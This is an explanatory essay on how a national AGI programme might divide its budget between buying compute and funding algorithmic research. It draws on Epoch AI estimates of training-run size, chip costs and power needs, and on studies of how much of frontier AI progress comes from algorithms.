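# Splitting a national AGI budget between buying compute and funding algorithmic research

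## The choice a national programme faces

A national AGI programme is an effort that a government starts and pays for to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental work as well as people can. The government can buy computer chips to train a larger model, or it can fund research into methods and data that produce a better model with the same chips. Both make the finished system more capable, but money spent on one is not available for the other.

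### The 2024 recommendation and US policy since

The best-known proposal for such a programme came from a body that advises Congress on the security side of trade with China. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, in its *2024 Report to Congress*, put a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it at the top of its 32 recommendations. All twelve commissioners voted for the report. They defined AGI as systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains, which would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. (The second half of that definition asks for a good deal more than the first.)

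The commissioners recommended two specific steps. The first is for Congress to authorise and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The second is for the secretary of defense to give items in the AI supply chain a "DX rating", the highest priority grade for defence orders, which suppliers must fill before any others. The Commission named no sum, as Digital Watch noted in *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China*. It also didn't specify a split between chips and research. Both steps concern purchases from companies and neither mentions hiring researchers, though a contract with an AI company would presumably include work by its researchers.

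Two other descriptions of the programme are more detailed, and they differ in how much weight they give to hardware. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, a post from the research group Epoch AI, defined it by three features: the US government starts it, it pools the private sector's AI resources, and its investment in compute reaches the share of national income that the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme took at its peak, or $122 billion to $244 billion a year. They therefore measured the programme's size by its spending on hardware. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, took nearly the opposite view in a January 2025 memo to the president, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*. It argued that the country could afford several such programmes in parallel because "AGI is not a pure hardware game", though the first item on its list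 was a large computing cluster on a military base.

No programme the US government had announced by early December 2026 fits any of these descriptions, although the official language might suggest otherwise. On 29 September, in a *Fact Sheet* (2026), the White House announced an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", and the government's policy site, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, now describes a national race for "Super Intelligence". On 4 October President Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to coordinate federal efforts. Trump did not say what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

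The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, comes closest in rhetoric, since officials compare its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to it across 278 projects. But it aims to speed up science in fields such as nuclear energy and new materials. The Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 stressed in *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026) that it is not an attempt to train a bigger chatbot.

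The administration prefers cooperating with the companies that build frontier models to regulating them, as Robles (2026) described in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. In June the White House was also exploring a public stake in the industry, according to Datoc (2026) in *Trump to meet with AI executives as he explores public stake*. But such a stake would not by itself let the government run the laboratories or give it a research budget to divide.

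The Commission's own attention seems to have shifted too. Its *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, published on 18 November, makes 30 recommendations. The AI and chip proposals that Radio Free Asia picked out in *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) concern security checks on Chinese models that anyone can download, and proof from exporters that selling advanced chips to China does not leave American buyers short. None of these proposals is for a state programme to build AGI, so the budget is still hypothetical for the United States. In China, the Special Competitive Studies Project counted at least two national programmes that openly aim at AGI, both research institutes in Beijing.

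### Training, compute and algorithms

An AI model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine how it responds to an input. Training a model means feeding it a great deal of data and gradually changing its parameters to improve its output. Researchers measure the arithmetic this takes in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Berg and Ho estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and that training Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took around 4 × 10²⁶, about twenty times as much.

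Compute means both this arithmetic and the chips that do it. The compute in a training run equals the number of chips, times the operations each chip actually completes per second, times the length of the run in seconds. A government can therefore double a run's compute by using twice as many chips, waiting for chips that are twice as fast, or training for twice as long.

More training compute has generally produced more capable models, and regularly enough for developers to plan around it. But two developers with identical chips can end up with very different models. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods or data that lets a model reach the same capability with less training compute. One example is the move in language processing from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which underlies today's language models. Another is filtering out low-quality training data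 so that less compute is wasted on it. Epoch AI prefers the term "software progress" in an essay for its Gradient Updates newsletter, because better data may account for most of the improvement and "algorithmic" suggests otherwise.

The essay explains the measurement with a graph. Put training compute on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical, and draw the line that models follow under the old method. A better method moves the line to the left, since each level of capability now takes less compute. The factor by which the requirement falls is the compute efficiency gain, and multiplying it by the physical compute gives effective compute:

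effective compute = compute efficiency gain × training compute

Suppose a programme plans a run on 10,000 chips, and one of its researchers finds a method that halves the compute needed for any given capability, a compute efficiency gain of 2. The programme can use 5,000 chips to train the model it had planned, or use all 10,000 to train a model that would have required 20,000 under the old method. For that run, the discovery is worth as much as 10,000 more chips. If a chip with its share of the building and power supply costs $40,000 (a round figure for illustration), the discovery is worth $400 million.

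Better methods and more hardware each make the other more valuable, because their effects multiply. A discovery worth $4 million to a university with 100 chips would be worth $40 billion to a state with a million chips.

The example covers only a single run. After that run, a method costs nothing to use again, while chips draw power and grow obsolete, but a rival can copy the method. The example also assumes that the gain is a factor of 2 at every size of run. This is true of some methods, but others are scale-dependent improvements, whose compute efficiency gain changes, and usually grows, with the amount of training compute. A method that looks minor in a small test may therefore matter a great deal in a large run.

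### Three budget lines

A programme's spending on building a model falls into three lines.

| Budget line | What the money buys | What it adds to |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | Chips, power and buildings for the run that produces the released model | Training compute |
| Experiment compute | Chip time for testing ideas, trial runs and generating data before the final run | Compute efficiency |
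| People and data | Researchers and engineers, and training material from outside suppliers | Compute efficiency |

The second line exists because researchers can't tell from theory alone whether a new method works. They have to train models with and without it, usually small ones at several sizes, and compare the results. Berg and Ho point out that a large jump in training compute also tends to need scaling experiments, to check that a method still works as models grow, and "derisking runs", to find failures before the expensive run begins. They suggest that such work partly explains why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took more time and far more human effort to train than expected.

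The third line is small next to a large cluster but not trivial. Surge AI, a supplier of training data, has had revenue above $1 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data-related costs, as Epoch AI notes. Part of that spending pays for practice environments, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its score. In 2024, the chapter *IV. The Project* of *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, forecast a US government project with a core team of a few hundred researchers and a trillion-dollar cluster. Paying 300 researchers $10 million each would cost $3 billion a year, or 0.3% of the cost of that cluster. A shortage of money is therefore unlikely to be the reason if a programme on that scale lacks researchers.

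Buying compute and funding research overlap in these budget lines, because the compute used for experiments is hardware bought for research. Suppose a programme has $10 billion and spends $5 billion on the final run, $4 billion on experiments and $1 billion on people and data. Hardware accounts for 90% of the budget if spending is sorted by supplier, and research accounts for 50% if it is sorted by purpose. Both figures are correct, so comparing one programme's hardware share with another's research share would not show which of them favours algorithms.

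A ministry that has ordered 100,000 chips has fixed the total for the first two budget lines but not the split between them, because the same chips can run experiments for nine months and then do the final training run. The people who schedule the cluster decide the split when they allocate chip time. Data can also fall under two lines, since a programme can buy it from a supplier or use its own chips to generate it with an existing model.

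### The next dollar

A budget office needs to know the marginal return on compute and on algorithmic research, meaning what the next dollar spent on each would add, rather than the average return on past spending. Asking whether chips or algorithms matter more doesn't help divide the budget, because a programme needs both to build a model.

If a programme is already spending $10 billion on chips for the final run, another $100 million buys 1% more chips at constant prices and raises effective compute by 1%. Spending that $100 million on research is better only if it raises compute efficiency by more than 1% in time for the run. If the programme is spending $100 billion on chips, another $100 million adds only 0.1%, so research has to raise efficiency by only more than 0.1% to be the better choice.

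The effect of research on efficiency is harder to predict, and it depends on two more quantities. The first is the accessible research stock, which is all past research, by anyone, that a programme can use without funding it again. This includes published papers but not a rival's trade secrets, unless they leak. The second is the returns to research, an exponent usually written r. Doubling cumulative research effort multiplies compute efficiency by 2 to the power r, so doubling effort doubles efficiency if r is 1 and raises it by about 41% if r is 0.5. According to Epoch AI, estimates of r fall on both sides of 1 and are very uncertain.

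In an invented example, the accessible stock represents $50 billion of past effort and r is 1. A further $100 million of research enlarges the stock by 0.2% and raises efficiency by about 0.2%. Spending that money on chips instead would add 1% to the hardware of a programme with $10 billion of chips, but only 0.1% to that of a programme with $100 billion. The smaller programme therefore gains more from chips, while the larger one gains about twice as much from research.

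All this assumes that money turns into research at a steady rate. Whether it does depends on how easily researchers and experiment compute can replace each other, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, a programme short of researchers can make up for it with more experiments. If it is below 1, each input is needed to make good use of the other, so extra chips sit idle or are used to test bad ideas while the programme looks for staff.

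Two claims are central to arguments about what a government should do here. The first is that algorithms supply about half of progress at the frontier, where "half" means half of the doublings in effective compute. If training compute grows fourfold in a year, the baseline trend that Berg and Ho use, and compute efficiency also grows fourfold, effective compute grows sixteenfold, which is four doublings, two from each source. Measurements of whether efficiency has kept pace with training compute are rough. Even if the claim is true, it describes an average over past spending and does not imply that a government should split its budget evenly. Some of the gains credited to algorithms may also have appeared only because developers ran a few older ideas on ever more chips.

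The second claim is that governments cannot hire the people who produce those algorithms, mainly because public pay scales stop far below what AI companies offer. If it holds, and if the elasticity of substitution is low, a ministry's research money buys little, and the next dollar should go to chips almost regardless of how much algorithms have contributed in the past. But a government can get research done without employing the researchers itself. The Commission proposed contracting with companies, and Aschenbrenner expected something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. A programme might also copy what others have published, or use AI systems to do part of the research. How much the hiring problem should shift the budget depends on how well these alternatives work.

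## What a national budget buys in hardware

The benefit of spending another dollar on chips depends on what they cost, how long they stay useful, and who else is bidding for them. In a short calculation, Berg and Ho estimated that an Apollo-scale budget of $244 billion a year, with three years of purchases, would allow a training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, roughly 300 times the size of Grok 3's.

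### From dollars to FLOP

Berg and Ho start from the H100, an Nvidia chip that the industry now uses as a yardstick for compute. They put its performance at 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second per dollar, or about $45,000 a chip. They assume that a dollar buys 1.3 times as much speed each year as the year before, and that 80% of the budget goes to hardware.

| Step | Calculation | Running result |
|---|---|---|
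| Hardware's share of one year's budget | $244 billion × 0.8 | $195 billion |
| Three years of purchases, at first-year prices | × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) | $779 billion |
| Speed of those chips with 16-bit numbers | × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar | 1.7 × 10²² FLOP per second |
| Speed with 8-bit numbers | × 2 | 3.4 × 10²² FLOP per second |
| Speed the chips actually reach | × 0.4 | 1.4 × 10²² FLOP per second |
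| A run of 100 days | × 8.64 million seconds | 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

The doubling in the fourth row comes from storing numbers in 8 bits rather than 16, which is less precise but twice as fast. The 0.4 is the utilisation rate. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data, so they complete only about 40% of the operations they could in theory.

The run depends on spending $732 billion over three years, not just one year's $244 billion, the figure compared with Apollo. Berg and Ho also describe the run as about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. That multiple fits the rounded 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in their introduction, but 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is about 5,700 times GPT-4's training compute.

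Two of the inputs now have newer values. Servers make up 60% of the cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and networking adds to that. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts IT hardware at $30 billion of the $44 billion up-front cost per gigawatt, or 68%, so 80% looks high. But Epoch AI also found that performance per dollar has risen by about 49% a year since 2023, faster than the assumed 30%. It barely rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

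| Input changed | Size of the run |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Manhattan Project share, $122 billion a year | 5.9 × 10²⁸ |
| One year of purchases instead of three | 3.0 × 10²⁸ |
| 16-bit numbers | 5.9 × 10²⁸ |
| 60% of the budget on hardware | 8.9 × 10²⁸ |
| Performance per dollar rising 49% a year | 1.4 × 10²⁹ |
| A run of 200 days | 2.4 × 10²⁹ |

Using both newer values gives about 1.0 × 10²⁹, so the two changes nearly cancel. None of these changes is large for this field, since a factor of two equals about six months of growth on the fourfold-a-year trend.

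### Counting chips, and powering them

Berg and Ho checked the result with a different method. They estimated the AI hardware already in the United States at $99 billion, based on Nvidia's sales less depreciation, and projected that American buyers would add about $230 billion a year. Together, these amount to 27 million H100 equivalents, with each chip counted by its speed relative to an H100. They estimated that a 100-day run on all this hardware would perform about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which seems too high on their own assumptions. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's rated speed as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. At 40% of that speed, 27 million chips would complete about 1.8 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days, and reaching 3 × 10²⁹ would require 65%.

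The first route treats the budget as new money, while the second adds up chips that private companies were going to buy anyway and assigns them all to one project. This difference matters more than the gap between their answers.

The power estimate is the part of the calculation that has aged worst. Berg and Ho estimated that 27 million H100 equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW), somewhat more than New York City uses on average. That figure rests partly on the assumption that the chips draw 40% of their rated power, but a chip waiting for data still uses a good deal of electricity, and a site needs a power connection that can handle peak demand. At full rated power, the figure is 18.5 GW.

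Data from actual fleets also suggest that 27 million H100 equivalents would need well over 7.4 GW. OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 for about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At that ratio, 27 million would need about 29 GW, and two years of the efficiency gains that Berg and Ho assume would only reduce that to 15 GW. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that 15 million need more than 10 GW, which scales to at least 18 GW for 27 million.

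Berg and Ho argued that power would not hold a programme back, because American companies had already planned 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity for 2027, which is enough to cover 7.4 GW. It would not cover 15 GW. They price 7.4 GW of gas plant at only about $8 billion, so construction time is a bigger obstacle than money. Power plants above 3 GW have historically taken about five years to build. A government can shorten this more than a company can. The Defense Production Act, a US law on industrial supply in emergencies, would let it move its orders to the front of the queue and requisition electricity from nearby plants.

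It could also spread the run over several sites. Berg and Ho treated putting the whole run at a single site as the worst case, and that would be extreme. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million H100 equivalents, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028.

### Merging what companies already have

A government could enlarge the biggest project by merging developers' compute instead of buying chips. Berg and Ho estimate that merging the compute of American developers would give the largest project four to five times its current compute, which is about a year's growth at the trend rate.

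Epoch AI's newer estimates give a slightly smaller factor. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100 equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's frontier laboratory 1.00 million and SpaceXAI 0.62 million. The total of 6.1 million is 3.5 times what OpenAI used. These estimates are uncertain, and DeepMind's figure could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million. To reach four or five times OpenAI's compute, the state would have to take another one to two and a half million H100 equivalents from elsewhere, such as Google's cloud business or Instagram's recommendation systems.

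Buying the 4.4 million H100 equivalents that a merger would add to OpenAI's fleet would cost about $250 billion at Berg and Ho's prices, counting buildings and other costs, so a merger is worth about one year of an Apollo-scale budget. The state would still have to take over leases or compensate owners, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others. Much of the capacity also serves customers (about half of OpenAI's in 2025), and a run on all 6.1 million H100 equivalents would mean switching off products that around a billion people use. A merger also adds capacity only once, and after it the project can grow no faster than new chips are delivered.

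### How large company budgets have become

In mid-2025, an Apollo-scale budget far exceeded what any single AI company was spending. The gap has since narrowed quickly. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023. It spent $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Epoch AI puts its third-quarter spending at nearly $10 billion. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company's commitments to future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure, total about $895.4 billion.

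OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times what it spent in 2025. The final number may be higher, because The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that spending accelerated sharply in the second half of the year. Cash burn is total spending minus income, so it is not a measure of compute. Adding the $45 billion burn to revenue of about $35 billion, reported by Dina (2026) in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, would put OpenAI's total outlay somewhere near $80 billion. Its longer-term plans have grown too. In February it gave investors a compute target of $600 billion, and by July the projection was $856 billion, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

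The companies that own most of the data centres spend even more. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had over $210 billion in capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 and expect $720 billion to $740 billion for the full year (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). A national programme of $122 billion to $244 billion would be a sixth to a third of that annual total.

Comparing the programme's budget directly with OpenAI's is misleading, because $244 billion is a purchase price and OpenAI's $50 billion is mostly a year's rent. In Epoch AI's cost model, one gigawatt of AI data centre costs about $38 billion up front, or about $8.5 billion a year to own and run. A year of Apollo-scale spending would buy about 6.4 GW, which would cost $55 billion a year, close to what OpenAI is paying in 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that outside forecasters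 expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026. Three years of such purchases would bring the programme to about 19 GW, while OpenAI's own forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. So the full programme would probably have more compute than any one company, but less than twice as much as OpenAI if that forecast holds. The thousandfold jumps in the 2025 analysis compare the programme with models that companies had already trained, and those companies have bought more compute since.

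### Prices, wear and trial runs

Berg and Ho acknowledged that they left out the effect of the programme's own demand on prices. Prices in 2026 give some idea of how large that effect could be. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of the year, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to Anthropic and OpenAI. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic bought about $5 billion of compute on short-term contracts in the third quarter. Anthropic wrote in its filing that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year deals. It also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of SpaceXAI's older Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Buying 300,000 H100s outright at Berg and Ho's price would cost $13.5 billion.

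Rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips then fell by 30% to 40% within weeks in late 2026, according to 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), which relays reporting by The Information. It attributes the drop to a US export order that left extra chips on the American market, more expensive financing and delays in building data centres. A national programme might not benefit much, because it would want the large clusters used for training. Elon Musk confirmed that SpaceX had cut its rents for small clusters but said that prices for large ones were still rising, though as a seller he has an interest in saying so.

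Chips also lose value quickly. If a dollar buys 49% more performance each year, a chip bought in the programme's first year delivers less than half the performance per dollar of one bought in the third. Berg and Ho's formula still counts every first-year chip as working at full speed when the run begins. In Epoch AI's model, a one-gigawatt site costs about $13 billion a year if the IT equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. A government that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep buying hardware after the first cluster is finished.

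The trial runs before the final one also add a delay. Suppose the programme never trains a model with more than ten times the compute of the last one that worked. Starting from Grok 3's 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it needs runs of 4 × 10²⁷ and 4 × 10²⁸ before it attempts 1.2 × 10²⁹. Together these take about 37% as much compute as the final run, which is affordable. But each run has to finish, and researchers have to understand what went wrong in it, before the next can start. Doubling the chip order does little to shorten this process, so some of the hardware may lose value while idle.

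### When the state outbids private buyers

When a government buys chips that private buyers would otherwise have bought, its programme gets stronger but the total supply of chips doesn't grow. How often this would happen depends on how much suppliers can raise output when prices rise.

In an invented example, private buyers spend $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres, about the worldwide rate that Epoch AI expected for 2026, and their spending stays fixed when prices change. The state adds $244 billion, and suppliers deliver 1% more for every 1% rise in price. Prices and deliveries then both rise by about 11.5%. The state gets hardware that would have cost $219 billion at the old prices, and a little under half of it would otherwise have gone to private buyers. If suppliers could not raise output at all, prices would rise by 24% and all of the state's hardware would otherwise have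 gone to private buyers.

In the short run, supply looks closer to the second case. Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, limited AI chip production in 2025, according to a headline in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Sites with a large power connection are also scarce. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Private developers have generally not been short of money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that investors put into Anthropic's data centres and chips, for a plan the company announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. If companies can already pay for all the hardware they can get, another large buyer mostly makes the wait for it longer.

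However, suppliers can expand a great deal over two or three years. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's AI compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus in recent weeks. A state that bought unsold servers would not displace other buyers, but it would still need a site with enough power to run them.

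How much a purchase adds to frontier AI also depends on who would otherwise have used the chips. The five leading developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Buying chips that would have ranked advertisements increases the compute devoted to frontier AI, but buying chips that Anthropic would have trained on does not. Even then, the purchase could add something if the programme can combine those chips with others in a larger training run than any company would attempt.

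In the example above, a 1% larger hardware budget buys the programme only 0.9% more chips, and the net gain is about 0.5% after subtracting the chips that private buyers lose. If the same money spent on research would raise compute efficiency by 0.7%, chips would be the better choice for a government that cares only about its own programme. Research would be better if the government cares about the total compute available to everyone, provided others can use the research too.

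## Whether algorithms supply half of frontier progress

The return on additional research funding depends partly on how fast compute efficiency has been rising. The claim that algorithms supply about half of frontier progress rests on only a few measurements, and writers have used "half" to mean different things.

### Where the figure comes from

The best-known version of the claim is in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024). Aschenbrenner estimated that frontier training compute and algorithmic efficiency had each grown by about half an order of magnitude (a factor of 3.2) a year. Each would therefore supply about half of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude.

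Aschenbrenner's figure for language models came from Epoch AI research published by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) as *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a gain of 2.7 times a year. They compared this with earlier work showing that training compute doubled about every six months, or grew fourfold a year. Aschenbrenner rounds the two rates to the same number, but without rounding, algorithms account for 42% of the combined growth. Ho and colleagues also concluded that compute had contributed more.

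Aschenbrenner's own estimates for the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 also give algorithms less than half of the gain. He estimated that GPT-4 used 3,000 to 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2 and that better algorithms added another one to two orders of magnitude, which makes the algorithmic share between a fifth and a little over a third. He reached "roughly half" for the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but only through a loose argument from prices (the two models cost customers about the same at launch). He also thought algorithms might supply a majority if one counted "unhobbling", his word for techniques that get more out of a trained model, such as letting it reason step by step or use tools.

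*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, attributes "about half of current AI progress" to improved algorithms. It gives no calculation alongside the figure, and its definition of algorithmic progress is much broader than Aschenbrenner's, including changes of paradigm such as the move from game-playing systems to large language models. The accompanying *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines software as algorithms and data together. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, restated the claim in his blog post *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, saying that algorithmic progress accounts for half of all AI scaling since 2020.

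Aschenbrenner's estimate that algorithms supply half of progress leaves out unhobbling, while the same estimate in *AI 2027* appears to include it. If both estimates were right, compute's share would also have to differ between them.

### From growth rates to a share

Compute and efficiency multiply, so their shares have to be worked out on a logarithmic scale, on which multiplication becomes addition:

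algorithms' share = log(efficiency growth) ÷ [log(efficiency growth) + log(compute growth)]

If compute grows fourfold in a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold. Algorithms then supply 44% of the growth on a logarithmic scale, because the logarithm of 3 is 44% of the logarithm of 12.

| Efficiency gain per year | Algorithms' share if compute grows 4× a year | Share if compute grows 5× a year |
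|---|---|---|
| 2.23× | 37% | 33% |
| 3× | 44% | 41% |
| 4× | 50% | 46% |
| 10× | 62% | 59% |

Because algorithms' share of progress is calculated from logarithms, a large disagreement about the rate of efficiency gains changes the share only modestly. If compute grows fourfold a year, any efficiency gain between 2 and 8 times a year gives algorithms a share between 33% and 60%. "About half" is therefore a safe estimate even for someone who knows the rate very poorly.

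The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the most recent figure for compute growth, which is somewhat above fourfold. It estimates about fivefold growth a year for the most compute-intensive models, which would make training runs roughly 3,000 times larger by 2030 if it continued. Growth in individual years can differ considerably from this long-run trend. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. In February 2026 Epoch AI observed that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If compute did not grow at all in some year, all of that year's progress would count as algorithmic under the formula.

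### Two ways of measuring the rate

Outsiders have to infer a laboratory's efficiency gains from its released models, using each model's release date, a score for its capability and an estimate of its training compute. Developers often keep the actual compute figure secret.

One method tracks the compute needed for a fixed score. The researcher picks a narrow band of capability, finds the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fits a line whose slope is the rate of progress. This requires few assumptions, but each band usually contains only a handful of models, so one pair can distort the estimate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI points out that a fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or about 240 million times, in a year.

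Scher (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used this method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. One way of reading his slopes gives the 60× in the title, and their median is 16×. Considering other evidence, he expected algorithmic progress of about 20× over the next year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. A commenter on the original post gave several reasons why such figures may be too high, including that developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks and that test questions leak into training data.

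Scher was also measuring catch-up progress, which is how fast the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls. The developer at the frontier may progress more slowly because, unlike those catching up, it can't train on the output of a stronger model.

The other method fits a statistical model to many AI models at once. Ho and colleagues (2024) began with a scaling law, an equation that predicts a language model's error from its size and the amount of text it learned from:

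error = A ÷ (effective parameters)^α + B ÷ (effective data)^β

Effective parameters are the actual parameters multiplied by a factor that grows at a constant rate each year, and effective data works the same way. The fitted growth rates show how much less of each resource a newer model needs to reach the same performance. The analysis covers 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and compares about 90 versions of the equation. In the preferred version, the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Pooling the ten best versions gives a similar central estimate of 7.8 months but a wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6 months. Across that wider interval, the compute needed falls by a factor of between 1.6 and 256 per year.

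A limitation of that study is that it measured how well models predict text, which is only loosely related to what people want from them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, instead combined 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale covering 179 models. They then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

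Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, because Meta trained each generation at several sizes with the same recipe. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models, excluding those trained on a stronger model's output. The exponential of 0.297/0.168 is about 6, so efficiency rose about sixfold a year.

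The weak point is k, which is estimated from only four models in each generation. LLaMA 2 alone implies an efficiency gain of 4 times a year, and LLaMA 3.1 alone implies 20. When k is low, compute does little to raise capability, so a larger efficiency gain must account for the same improvement. Across the three generations, the estimates and their intervals range from 1 to 50 times a year.

The same data also give the share without an outside figure for compute growth. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, and Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate that it would have risen by about 0.3 with training compute held fixed, which is 54% of the total. Their range for the fixed-compute figure is 0.1 to 0.5 units, so the share could be anywhere from 18% to 91%.

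Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used another measure of capability, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate. In their model, algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute. If that is right, part of the progress credited to algorithms would not occur without growth in compute.

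### The estimates side by side

Unlike these studies of released models, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) ran experiments. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they trained small models with older and newer designs and extrapolated the results to larger ones, which matters because some of the gains depend on scale. Epoch AI converts their result to algorithmic progress of 2.23 times a year for training runs of about 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI also gives its own best guess for all training, including the later stages that most studies miss.

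The last column below applies the formula to each estimate, with compute growing fourfold a year.

| Source | Method | Efficiency gain per year | Interval | Algorithms' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Statistical model | 3× | 1.5–64× (95%) | 44% (23–75%) |
| Scher | Compute for a fixed score, plus judgement | 20× | 2–200× (80%) | 68% (33–79%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Statistical model | 6× | 1–50× (95%, across LLaMA generations) | 56% (0–74%) |
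| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Statistical model | 3× | 2–40× (95%) | 44% (33–73%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments | 2.23× | None | 37% |
| Epoch AI (2026) | Judgement | 10× | 2–50× (80%) | 62% (33–74%) |

The interval for Ho and colleagues (2024) is wider than the one they first published because it uses updated data. The rows are not fully independent, because Anson Ho is the lead author of two of the papers and wrote the Epoch AI essay that contains the best guess. The *International AI Safety Report* takes its range of 2 to 6 times a year from a 2024 study. That range matches the interval Ho and colleagues first published, so it probably adds no new evidence.

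Some cruder comparisons give similar rates. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on a broad knowledge test despite using about the same training compute, from which Epoch AI derives a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* reports gains of about 1 to 10 times a year from comparisons at fixed compute within Alibaba's Qwen family. The price of running a model to reach a given score on graduate-level science questions has fallen by a factor of 3.22 a year (90% interval 1.54 to 6.75) for models with downloadable weights, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, according to figures in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Training costs may not fall at the same rate, though.

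### When laboratories differ in quality

Most of the statistical estimates make the plainly false assumption that all developers have equally good algorithms and data at any given time. Whitfill (2025) argued in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this can badly distort the estimated rate of progress, because laboratories decide how much compute to use after seeing how good their algorithms are.

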